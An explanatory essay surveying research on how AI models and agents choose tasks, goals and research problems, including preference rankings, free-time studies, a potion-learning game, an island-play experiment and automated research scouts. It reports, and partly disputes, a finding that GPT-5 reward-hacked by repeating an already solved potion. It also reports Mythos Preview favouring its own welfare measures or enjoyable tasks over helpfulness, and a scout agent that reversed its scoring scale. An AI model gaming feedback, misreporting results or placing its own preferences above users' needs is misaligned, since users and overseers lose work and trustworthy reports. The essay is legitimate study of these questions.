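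A language model also rated each task on seven qualities, and its ratings of helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether Claude would pick the task. Of the four Claude models compared, Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficult tasks, and the link between difficulty and preference appeared to grow with capability. This seems to reverse Opus 4's slight preference for easy tasks, but the two experiments used different tasks and methods. The comparison between the four newer models is therefore better evidence of a trend.

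Difficult tasks also tended to be more complex (r = 0.83) and more novel (r = 0.76), so difficulty itself may not explain the model's preference. Anthropic investigated this by changing some of the tasks Mythos Preview preferred most, which involved inventing languages. The preference was just as strong when the task was to invent a new kind of music, mathematics or ecology, but much weaker when the language task was reduced to making a simple vocabulary list. This suggests a preference for complex, novel work more than for languages in particular.

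The models' preferences differed mainly near the top of the rankings. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured debugging and mathematical proofs, while Mythos Preview favoured philosophical and futuristic creative projects. All four models ranked much the same harmful requests at the bottom, including harassment and sabotage. Gilg and colleagues could use the same internal pattern to control the choices of Google's Gemma-3-27B about equally well whether or not one of the tasks was harmful. At least in that model, aversion to harm seems to be part of the same comparison as other preferences.

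Anthropic repeated the Mythos Preview experiment with different prompts. The standard prompt told the model the choice was entirely up to it. Other versions used more casual wording, told the model other agents would do the leftover tasks, or asked which task was most enjoyable or engaging. The rankings from all these versions had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. But when the prompt asked for the most helpful task, the correlation with the standard ranking was only 0.48.

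In one example, Mythos Preview chose to design an art installation about an animal's sensory world instead of a cheap water filter. In its reasoning, it described the filter as "more useful" and the installation as "genuinely captivating". The same model can rank the same list of jobs in a substantially different order when told to pick the most helpful job than when told to pick any job. This may be the most practical finding in the card for somebody who gives a model a list of jobs.

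Wording can also change the preferences a model states about its own circumstances. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between saving a user a few hours and having Anthropic adopt a measure for the model's welfare. It chose the welfare measure 83% of the time when the prompt came from Anthropic's welfare team, but 59% when the prompt didn't mention the team. When the alternative was preventing a minor harm, it chose the welfare measure 12% of the time.

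Later system cards also cover task preferences, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 chose welfare measures over helpfulness less often than most earlier models. In a passage about Claude Opus 5.5 quoted in thezvi's *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, Anthropic says its welfare results probably reflect the model's character and tone as well as its awareness of being tested, and that it can't yet separate these influences.

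### An independent replication

A small independent replication tested whether the Claude Opus 4 results extend to other models. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose from the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated tasks in the published examples, along with "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The ratings came from a Bradley–Terry model with "Do nothing" set to zero. The models only had to name a task, not do it, so the replication tested stated preferences.

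Both models rated the same tasks above and below zero, whether they answered freely or in a format that forced a choice. This test was fairly easy to pass, because the ten tasks came from the two extremes and the bad ones included making a deadly virus. The strength of the preferences varied considerably with the model and the answer format. When answering freely, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, so the ratings of those tasks were much less certain.

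The replication also offered sequences of two tasks. A sequence's rating tended to rise with the sum of its tasks' separate ratings, but only loosely. Haiku 4.5 rated many single tasks above doing nothing, yet rated doing nothing above sequences of the same tasks. One possible explanation is that each extra task adds effort that the separate ratings don't capture. Whatever the reason, a tester can't safely add up a model's ratings of single tasks to predict whether it will accept a day's work.

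### What models do with free time

Wang and colleagues also asked each of the 20 models to write about anything it chose, without a menu, and collected 20 texts from each. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 336 of the 400 texts (84%) contemplative in tone. The next most common tones were whimsical (19 texts) and lyrical (17). Memory was the most common theme (38 texts), followed by attention (28). Other common themes included silence, stillness and imperfection. The models rarely wrote the practical explanations that make up most of their ordinary work.

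The 84% figure depends on the judgement of one model, which also wrote some of the texts. The instruction also asked for writing, and language models may treat a thoughtful essay as the standard response to such a request. The models might have had less in common if the instruction had allowed other activities.

In a separate set of sessions, the researchers told each model that it had some free time and gave it up to ten turns in a fresh computer environment with a command line, web search, a tool for reading web pages and a way to stop. The models' choices differed much more than their essays had. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set, or to run the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules create moving patterns. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

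More capable models used more tools (r = 0.65) and covered more topics in a session (r = 0.56). Ability clearly explains part of this difference. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3 often got confused by the tools and quit early, so their short sessions are poor evidence that they were less interested in exploring. The ten-turn limit also affected the strongest models most, because they were more likely to use all their turns. Neither the essays nor the sessions show what a model would do with a week of free time.

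Anthropic found an even stronger convergence when it connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved to cosmic unity and other spiritual themes, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation in a sample of 200.

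But when the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before they reached the spiritual phase, their most striking behaviour. Like the contrast between essays and tool use, this shows that what models do in "free time" depends on the options they are given.

### Are these preferences emergent?

Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences emergent, meaning that the goals of training don't easily explain them. A dislike of tedium, for example, seems to go against a developer's commercial interests, because many users want AI to take over tedious work. Intensive training in coding may explain why models like technical work, but the researchers see no similar reason for models to avoid real estate or to favour abstract reflection over troubleshooting.

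This argument understates the difference between doing tasks and choosing them. Developers mostly train models on assigned tasks. Rewarding a model for sorting a list correctly raises its success rate at sorting, but doesn't directly make it more likely to choose sorting over another task. If training rarely includes such choices, what the model chooses may depend largely on side effects of training and habits it already had. It would then be unsurprising for the model to have preferences that no training goal explains, and their existence wouldn't show where they came from.

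Human writing is one plausible source of these tastes. People complain about repetitive work and write thoughtful essays about memory, and a model that learns from their texts could reproduce both attitudes. Later training could also be responsible, for example if the people who rate answers reward a reflective style. Gilg and colleagues found that a model's preferences can change with its persona, so some tastes may belong to the character it plays.

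To separate these sources, researchers could test a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. If the base model already avoided tedious lists, later training would not be the original cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no base models to compare. The comparison would be difficult because base models are often bad at following instructions such as "pick one task and complete it".

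The claim about real estate has another problem, which is that tasks from the same sector can also share other features, such as length, clarity or the documents they require. The GDPval prompt mentioned that some tasks came with reference files but asked models to decide from the description alone. If real estate tasks relied more on such files, models might avoid them because the descriptions looked incomplete. The researchers accept that a feature correlated with their labels could cause the preferences.

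The claim about tedium depends on treating output length, including any reasoning tokens, as a measure of effort. But tasks with equally long outputs can differ in how demanding they are. A sorted list is wrong if a single entry is out of place, while most words in a metaphor could be changed without making it wrong. What Wang and colleagues call an aversion to tedium could partly be an aversion to work that requires precision.

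Developers deliberately train models to refuse dangerous requests, so training is a much more obvious explanation for preferences about harm than for a preference for leisure or against real estate. The word "emergent" therefore describes the leisure and real estate preferences better than the results as a whole, but even there it is best read as "not yet explained".

### Could skill explain the choices?

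Wang and colleagues didn't measure how well the models would do on each option, so differences in success could explain some of the choices. The tedious lists are the clearest case because they have right answers and errors add up. If a model converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time, it gets a list of 80 entirely right 45% of the time (0.99⁸⁰) and a list of 160 entirely right 20% of the time (0.99¹⁶⁰). Metaphors can't be wrong in the same way. A model that chose tasks only to minimize mistakes would therefore pick the shorter tedious list but have less reason to pick the shorter creative one, which is the pattern the researchers found.

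This explanation does not easily explain why more capable models tended to avoid long lists more. A model with 99.9% accuracy per item would get the two lists entirely right 92% and 85% of the time. The difference shrinks from 25 percentage points to 7, so better models should have less reason to avoid long lists. Skill could still account for the trend if better models are more aware of possible errors or put more weight on avoiding them, but nobody has tested either possibility in this experiment.

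Skill may also contribute to the choice of office work. Models with higher scores on a coding index gave higher ratings to software developers' tasks (r = 0.47). This is consistent with models preferring work they do well, although coding training could also have created the preference directly. Models may be less likely to choose Quora questions that ask for recommendations because they don't know the user's situation or the latest products.

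The size of a model's preferences doesn't show how much they reflect taste rather than competence, because the weight the model gives to success is unknown. A gap of 600 Elo points is about 3.45 logits, the units of the formula that separates taste from competence. If the weight is 10, a difference of 35 percentage points in success rates would produce the whole gap. If the weight is 2, even the largest possible difference in success rates would produce only 347 points, and the rest would have to come from taste.

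Some results count against a simple preference for success, and no single rule about avoiding mistakes fits them all. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks, although many of the ones it liked were open-ended creative projects, which are hard to fail outright. Haiku 4.5 liked debugging and proofs, where errors are much easier to detect. Ethical judgements often have no single right answer, yet they were among the least popular questions for all 20 models in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

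A follow-up could assign every model both tasks in each pair, score the results and add the success rates to the formula for its choices. Scoring the answers that Wang and colleagues published would take less work, but as in an exam with optional questions, there would be no answers to score for the options the models turned down.

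## How agents set themselves goals over many rounds

When testers ask a model to choose from a menu of tasks, they usually start each trial in a fresh session so that one choice can't affect the next. An agent that works for days accumulates notes, files and a record of what succeeded, and these can affect both which tasks it chooses later and how well it does them.

Both q and p now depend on the agent's history h. At step t, the agent picks task i with probability qᵢ(hₜ) and succeeds with probability pᵢ(hₜ). The pick and its outcome then become part of hₜ₊₁, so the agent's choices help determine its later abilities.

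Suppose the library team lets models A and B work for a month and keep notes. Model A mostly fixes bugs, fills its notes with details of the file format, and raises its success rate on such bugs from 80% to 90%. Model B mostly edits the guide and stays at 80%. The two agents now differ in ability, although nobody has retrained either model. They would still score the same on a benchmark that gave them both blank notes.

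### Choosing by success or by progress

An agent that always picks the goal it is most likely to reach has little reason to try anything else once it has mastered one. Robotics researchers, including Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frederic Kaplan and Verena Hafner in 2007, have worked on an alternative called *learning progress*, in which the agent favours goals at which its performance is changing. A simple version is

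LPᵢ = |recent success rate at i − earlier success rate at i|

qᵢ is proportional to exp(β · LPᵢ)

where β sets how strongly progress affects the choice. The absolute value sends the agent back to goals it is getting worse at. With β = 10 and invented success rates, the two rules lead to very different picks:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Picks if the agent follows recent success | Picks if it follows progress |
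|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| Half learned | 20% | 60% | 2% | 96% |
| Far too hard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Once the agent has mastered the middle goal, its progress there falls to zero and it moves on. The rule also keeps it from spending all its time on a goal that is far too hard.

Success rates can miss some kinds of progress. Someone trying to open a lock with 12 possible codes fails until they find the right one, but every failure rules out a code and improves the odds of the next attempt. Gaia Molinaro, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and three colleagues called this *latent* learning progress in 2024. They found that it influenced which goals people chose in a game about brewing potions.

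### A potion game with six goals

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave the same game to language models. The menu has six potions, four easy ones that take two ingredients each and two hard ones that take four. Each potion has one correct sequence of ingredients, which the player must find by trial and error. There are four ingredients to choose from, and the player can't use one twice in an attempt, so an easy potion has 12 possible sequences and a hard one has 24.

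The player must first attempt each potion twice, over 12 practice trials. In each of the next 144 trials, the player chooses a potion and ingredients, then sees whether the flask fills. The player then takes a surprise test and must make every potion four times without feedback. The test also includes two new potions whose recipes a player could work out from the others. Human players received no extra pay for learning recipes.

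The researchers compared 175 people from the 2024 study with 50 runs of each of five models, which played a text version of the game. Developers trained one of the models, Centaur, on psychology experiments to imitate human behaviour. The table shows averages. Entropy measures how widely each player spread their picks across the six potions, with a maximum of 1.79.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Centaur |
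|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success while choosing freely | 40% | 70% | 87% | 68% | 7% | 26% |
| Success when tested on all six | 64% | 99% | 22% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Success on the two new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of picks that were easy potions | 61% | 62% | 93% | 88% | 62% | 63% |
| Picks that repeated the previous potion | 54% | 53% | 93% | 94% | 93% | 35% |
| Entropy of picks | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.41 |

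GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B easily beat people when the models could choose their own goals, but did far worse than people on the test that followed. Before the test, the models had mostly kept making a potion they had already solved.

GPT-5's median success rate during free choice was 100%, so in at least half its runs it never failed in 144 trials. In those runs, it almost certainly knew a recipe before the free trials began. A player who guesses during practice, without repeating a wrong sequence, has about a 60% chance of finding at least one recipe. GPT-5 could then pick that potion every time and fill every flask. The five unsolved potions would not affect its score, because the completion rate weights each potion's success rate by how often the player picks it.

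The test gives all six potions equal weight. A player who knows one easy recipe gets 1/6 of the trials right, or 17%, and guessing at the other five adds about 6 percentage points. The total is 22%, the same as GPT-5's average.

A player who wants to learn all six recipes has to accept failures first. Even with perfect memory, finding them takes 45 failed attempts on average, about 11 of them during practice. The other 34 would lower the success rate over 144 free trials to 76%, even if the player made no more mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to this, with 70% during free choice and 99% on the test. Free-choice scores alone would have ranked GPT-5 above Gemini, although Gemini had learned almost all the recipes and GPT-5 little more than one.

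Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck in the opposite way, by repeatedly returning to a potion it had not solved. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list most often. This position bias probably explains its apparently human-like share of easy potions, since the first potion was easy in some versions of the game and hard in others. Its choice of potion doesn't explain why it failed to solve it, though, because 144 attempts are more than enough to try all 24 sequences. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the same underlying structure, its success rate during free choice rose from 7% to 45%. With made-up words, it was only 17%.

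People, by contrast, tended to work out the recipes one after another and then rehearse them in cycles. They picked easy potions 61% of the time, compared with the 67% expected from random picks, so they leaned slightly towards the hard ones. They also differed a great deal from one another, whereas runs of the same model were much alike. Even Gemini's runs were less similar to the closest person than people were to each other.

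Molinaro and colleagues see the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as a sign of reward hacking, in which a system earns positive feedback in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. That label seems too strong, because the instructions described a game in which players create potions, and GPT-5 did so in nearly nine trials out of ten. Nobody had told GPT-5 or the human participants to learn all the recipes, so the comparison does show a real difference in what each does by default. People may get bored of making the same potion 144 times, though, and it is unclear whether anything similar affects a model. A user could ask an agent to learn widely, but the experiment didn't test how the models would respond.

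### Reasoning, personas and newer models

GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so its results may be weak evidence of how it chooses when it has time to think. The researchers partly addressed this by asking three models to reason step by step, in at most 100 words, before each answer. GPT-5 became even more repetitive, picking the same potion again 98% of the time. It filled 99% of its flasks but scored only 32% on the test. Qwen3's repeat rate fell from 94% to 69%, and its test score doubled to 38%. Gemini got every test question on the six potions right and rotated through the potions more often than people did. Reasoning seems to have helped the models pursue what they were already pursuing, and only Qwen3 went from a narrow set of choices to noticeably more exploration.

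In another version, the prompt described the model as a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit. GPT-5 and Qwen3 hardly changed. Gemini went through all six potions in order about ten times per game, while people did so about twice, so the prompt made it behave less like a typical student.

Centaur dates from 2024 and the other four models from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Molinaro and colleagues also tried one newer model, GPT-5.4, at medium reasoning effort on a copy of the website that the human participants had used. It succeeded in 27% of the free trials and 18% of the test trials, and 93% of its picks were easy potions. Unlike GPT-5, it tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked. Some of this may be due to trouble operating a website, a problem the text version avoids. Even so, the result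 is a reason not to assume that a newer model or more reasoning will fix the problem.

### When to give up on a goal

Molinaro and colleagues ran a second experiment, based on a 2024 study by Eleanor Holton and colleagues, to test how long models stick with a goal. The player fills fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish. In each of 300 rounds, the game offers a certain amount of each animal, and the player chooses one kind to take. A net can hold only one kind, so switching to another empties it.

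Suppose a player has 20 of the 33 crabs needed to fill a net, and the game offers 2 crabs or 9 fish per round. If the offers stay the same, finishing the crabs takes seven more rounds, while starting again with fish takes four. The player should switch, but people often keep collecting crabs. The researchers measured this tendency by how much better switching had to be before a player was equally likely to switch or stay. An ideal player would score 0, and a positive score means staying too long.

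| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to stay too long | 3.17 | 2.49 | 4.55 | 2.67 | −1.68 |
| Nets filled | 38.6 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't in the table because it almost never switched. It abandoned its first choice of animal in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Position bias can't explain this, because the order of the offers changed every round. Gemini again came closest to people, although the human data were public and it may have seen them in training. Players were instructed to score as many points as possible, so the game tests how models manage goals within an assignment, and Claude's persistence was plainly a mistake. In the potion game, whether a choice is a mistake depends on the player's goal.

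### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a much more open setting than a menu of six potions. The MIT researchers put 13 agents on separate copies of a simulated island and left each there for 30 hours without a task. Each agent, called Eko, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Code, a coding tool. It received text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had hills and platforms, a tall column called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring.

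Every hour, the researchers reset the island and the agent's session. Only the agent's files survived, including a diary of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. Each hour could therefore affect the next only through what the agent had written down.

The agents built towers, climbed, laid out pictures in cubes, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and ran experiments. Some discoveries gave them more options. Agent 9 found that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes, and in its fourth hour it used 31 cubes to spell "EKO". Eight of the 13 agents reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Agent 12 drew a different figure on the ground nearly every hour. At the start of a session, it would check its list of earlier figures and choose a new one.

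The researchers gave the agents no task, but a file told each one that it was "naturally curious", got bored easily and loved exploring. To test how much this mattered, they ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five runs may be too few to detect a moderate effect, but the variety evidently doesn't depend on that description.

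Another form of encouragement remained in all the runs. The model often ended its turn as if it had finished, and a program then replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Some agents answered with a single full stop and did nothing else, but they couldn't end the session. The experiment therefore shows what these agents do when a program keeps prompting them to act, and they might have stopped without those prompts.

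The choice of model made a clearer difference than the description. Cloos and colleagues gave the full instructions, including the curious character, to five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent laid out a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or editing their files. Each model ran in its own developer's coding tool, which may explain some of the difference.

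### What the agents could do afterwards

After the 30 hours, the researchers assigned each agent four goals, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 identical agents that had never seen the island.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 agents built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
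| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one for five-block towers would arise only about 4% of the time. To find out what the experienced agents had learned, the researchers deleted specific notes from their files. The island's twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so building more requires the trick with the rock. Without its notes on that trick, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, but its scores on the other goals didn't change. This is strong evidence that the ability depended on the written notes.

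Six agents had also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. The researchers hadn't known that their island allowed this, because an AI coding tool had added the rule while writing the simulator. After they deleted the technique from agent 1's files, the agent took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the Spire instead of one. But it got more objects onto the Spire, apparently because it had been using the technique too readily and now went back to placing objects by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

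In an interview reported in ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Nathan Cloos called the improvement causal evidence that the agents' play resembles human and animal play in more than appearance. According to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, Berkeley cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu was impressed but more sceptical. She wanted more evidence about the cognitive functions behind the behaviour, and thought the paper left open whether the models were really playing. The deleted notes support her caution, because they show how the agents' activities improved their later performance but not why the agents chose those activities. Cloos and colleagues describe their account as behavioural and leave the underlying mechanisms open.

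The comparison also can't show that free choice teaches better than assigned practice, because no agents spent 30 hours on tasks set by somebody else. *ExplorationBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It puts AI systems in invented worlds with unfamiliar rules, lets them run experiments, and then sets them new problems. In one of these worlds, the median system solved 67.4% of the problems after designing its own experiments. The median fell to 41.2% when the systems instead received the experiments from their own best earlier run, and to 5.7% when they all received the same fixed set. Nine of the ten systems did better when they chose for themselves. One plausible reason is that a system picks each experiment to resolve something it is uncertain about at that point, and the same result is less useful when it doesn't address a current uncertainty. People had still set the overall aim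 of learning the world's rules, so the result concerns the choice of experiments more than the choice of goals.

When agents choose their own goals, some mistakes become hard to correct. An agent that underrates its chances at a goal may never try it, and so never get the evidence that would change its mind, whereas one that overrates its chances will try, fail and find out. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that it couldn't place the rock, but it happened to try again from a higher spot, succeeded, and used the rock to climb the Spire. Agent 12 wrote that jumping was useless for climbing, marked this as verified, and advised itself not to waste time on it. It never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours or in the tests that followed, although the other twelve agents had all learned to jump onto them.

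## How agents choose research problems

A research agent that picks a poor problem can do the work well and still produce nothing valuable. AI systems have recently solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so there is little doubt about their ability, but in the best-known cases people chose the problems.

### Famous results on assigned problems

Before releasing proofs in October 2026, OpenAI chose about 4,000 problems to pose to an unreleased model. According to thezvi (2026), it mostly used a single prompt, which told the model to give a full solution even if the problem was still open. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. Leech and colleagues note that the released proofs cover 90 of the top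 500 open problems in a ranking made by AI.

These results are excellent evidence about p but contain no information about q, because OpenAI chose the problems for the model. Its reasons were not always mathematical. The company says it started using its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

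In a case that Anthropic described in August 2026, a person chose the goal and the model chose how to pursue it. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. This is a conjecture from 1859 that certain zeros of a function, which determine how prime numbers are distributed, all lie on a single line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best bound of 41.6%.

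Claude chose which approaches to try and which earlier papers to combine. It is less clear that it chose the lesser problem, since Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product. Sumner also decided to continue after 650 failures, when an agent free to choose its problems might have moved on to another. His other messages were mostly encouragement, which seems to have helped Claude get past its initial scepticism.

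On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original hypothesis. The proof is about 250,000 pages long (Manderscheid, *From solving to 'digesting'*, 2026). Choosing this problem took no special judgement, because mathematicians had wanted a proof for 167 years.

### Thirteen runs with changing instructions

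In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), coding agents listed candidate questions, picked one, carried out the study and wrote a paper. Ko Fujimura, a researcher at Otsuma Women's University in Japan, kept revising the instructions over 13 development runs, including the one or two sentences that set the research area. The table groups the candidate questions by topic.

| Run | Model | Research area in the instructions | AI, AI tools or research practice | Computer systems or maths | Societal problems | Subject of the chosen study |
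|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Sol | None | 0 | 2 | 0 | A classical probability problem |
| 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science | 0 | 2 | 0 | Caches |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science; questions that could change someone's judgement | 4 | 3 | 3 | Tracking on local-government websites |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science; "AI-era problems" welcome | 13 | 1 | 2 | Editing tools for coding agents |
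| 5 | GPT-6 | As run 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Software that makes models follow a format |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science; readers are future AI research agents | 18 | 1 | 0 | Whether AI agents check welcome results less |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5.5 | As run 6 | 15 | 2 | 1 | Errors in reported benchmark scores |
| 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | As run 6 | 4 | 11 | 0 | Archives of learning curves |
| 9 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science; readers are people in the field | 0 | 15 | 0 | Document retrieval |
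| 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | As run 9 | 3 | 12 | 0 | Caches |
| 11 | GPT-6.1 Sol | No field; a hint about societal problems | 0 | 1 | 14 | Industrial chemicals in drinking water |
| 12 | GPT-6.1 Sol | As run 11, starting from new technologies | 2 | 0 | 15 | Monitoring disease through wastewater |
| 13 | Claude Opus 5.5 | As run 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Translating weather warnings |

The largest shift came between runs 10 and 11, which used the same model in the same environment. None of the 30 candidates in runs 9 and 10 concerned a societal problem, but 14 of the 15 in run 11 did. Fujimura had removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting, among other things, that the agent look for societal problems using open data.

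Fujimura warns that these are observations, not controlled comparisons, because the model, its environment and other parts of the instructions also changed between runs. For example, the instructions for run 11 also named new readers and told the agent not to derive topics from its own resource limits. The instruction about resource limits was a response to run 10, in which 7 of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, the kinds of constraint the agent was working under. Fujimura also sorted the candidates into topics. The 15 candidates from one run are not independent observations, because an agent that lists water pollution first may well list air pollution next.

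Still, the counts suggest where the wording has its effect. When an agent writes its own menu, its choice has two stages:

qᵢ = P(i gets on the list) × P(the agent picks i, given that it is on the list)

In run 11, 93% of the problems on the agent's finished list were societal, so the hint had largely determined the choice before the agent compared any candidates. A tester who gave the agent a ready-made list would measure only how it picks from a list, and could miss most of the hint's effect.

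The choice of problem also seems to depend on the model, but less so when the hint is strong. When the instructions named future AI research agents as readers, 33 of Claude Opus 5.5's 37 candidates were about AI or research practice, compared with 4 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 15. With the hint about societal problems, almost all of both models' candidates were about such problems, but 14 of Claude's 15 used Japanese institutions and data, while none of GPT-6.1 Sol's did.

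Fujimura then froze the instructions and ran GPT-6.1 Sol five more times. It wrote 77 candidates in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, but two of the five studies it chose were about wetlands, and the others were about tree cover, temperature extremes and crop diversity. Four of the five used the same kind of data, numerical summaries of satellite images that became available in 2025, although no run had access to the others. The instructions partly explain the repetition, because they required a recent technology, public data and answers the agent could check, and few resources meet all three conditions. A different model might have chosen other subjects under the same rules, but Fujimura didn't vary the model in these runs.

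Little is known about which problems an agent picks when nobody suggests an area. Run 1 came closest to testing this, but its agent listed only two candidates and finished after 12 minutes of its three hours. Fujimura never removed the field without also adding the hint.

### An agent that looked for records to break

The Infinity Machine, a research system built by independent researcher Harish Ganesan, sends AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 to work on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) reports that the system improved on four published records in quantum information in October 2026. One was for a circuit that prepares a state used in quantum error correction. The new circuit has 44 gates and takes six steps, while the best earlier 44-gate circuit took eight.

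Ganesan had chosen all four problems. In three later runs, an agent called the scout chose the problem and wrote the program that checks answers. Other agents then audited the task, searched for a solution and wrote a report. Ganesan did not intervene. All three runs tied the existing record.

| Run | What Ganesan's goal specified | What the scout chose | Record | Best valid result | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
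| 1 | An open problem in maths, quantum information or theoretical computer science with a record that a program can check | The largest set of 16-bit words that stay distinguishable after losing any two bits | 223 words | 223 words | None |
| 2 | A table of the smallest known sorting networks | A network that sorts 31 inputs | 180 comparisons | 180 comparisons | 179 comparisons, but one input stays unsorted |
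| 3 | A table of error-correcting codes that mix two- and three-valued symbols | A code with four binary and five ternary symbols | 186 words | 186 words | 189 words, but two of them conflict |

There is only weak evidence that the system can solve research problems but can't choose them. Nine of the fifteen problems that Ganesan chose were open problems in mathematics or quantum information, and the system broke the record on four of those nine. If each of the scout's problems had the same 4 in 9 chance of success, all three runs would still fail with probability (5/9)³, or about 17%.

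Allowing for the number of attempts weakens the comparison further. Two of the four advances came only in a second session, after the first had found nothing, whereas the scout's problems got one session each. After one session, the system had improved on the record for only two of Ganesan's nine problems, even counting a result it lost when the computer ran out of memory. At that rate, the probability of three failures in a row is (7/9)³, or 47%.

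Ganesan continued to help after he had chosen the problems. Between sessions he gave the agents a table of what earlier attempts had measured, and he rewrote the list of search strategies for mathematical problems. In the first mathematical session after that change, the agent followed a direction that his notes listed as untried and set one of the four records. But two of the other advances relied on ideas that appeared nowhere in his notes.

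The scout also did not have a free choice in every run. In runs 2 and 3, Ganesan named the table and the scout picked an entry from it. Only run 1 left the problem open, and even there the goal ruled out any problem without a checkable record. In run 2, the scout also accidentally reversed the scoring scale, so the existing record of 180 comparisons scored 0.455, while a better network with 179 would have scored only 0.364. Because the system reports its highest-scoring solution, it could have found a new record without reporting it, although it found none.

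A fairer experiment would take some problems from a person and some from the scout, then run them all through the same automatic system with the same budget and no further help. With enough problems, any remaining difference in success would come from the choice of problem.

### Bad judgement or a different aim

Even if the scout's choices turned out to be worse, the results alone wouldn't show why. An agent might choose badly because it misjudges its chance of success or the value of succeeding. Or it might judge both correctly but choose by another standard, such as what is novel or easy to finish.

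To tell these causes apart, a tester can ask the agent, before it chooses, to forecast its chance of success on each option and how valuable success would be to the user. The tester then has the agent attempt every option, including those it turned down, and checks whether the forecasts were accurate and whether the agent's choice was consistent with them.

Suppose the library team values a fix for the file-corruption bug at 10 points, a faster import function at 5 and an updated guide at 2. Model B usually picks the guide. The table shows each task's value multiplied by its chance of success, first with the team's figures and then with three possible sets of forecasts from model B.

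| | Bug | Import function | Guide | Best choice on these figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success, team's values | 0.80 × 10 = 8.0 | 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 | Bug |
| B underrates its coding | 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 | Guide |
| B misjudges what users need | 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.70 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 | Guide |
| B's forecasts are accurate | 0.80 × 10 = 8.0 | 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 | Bug |

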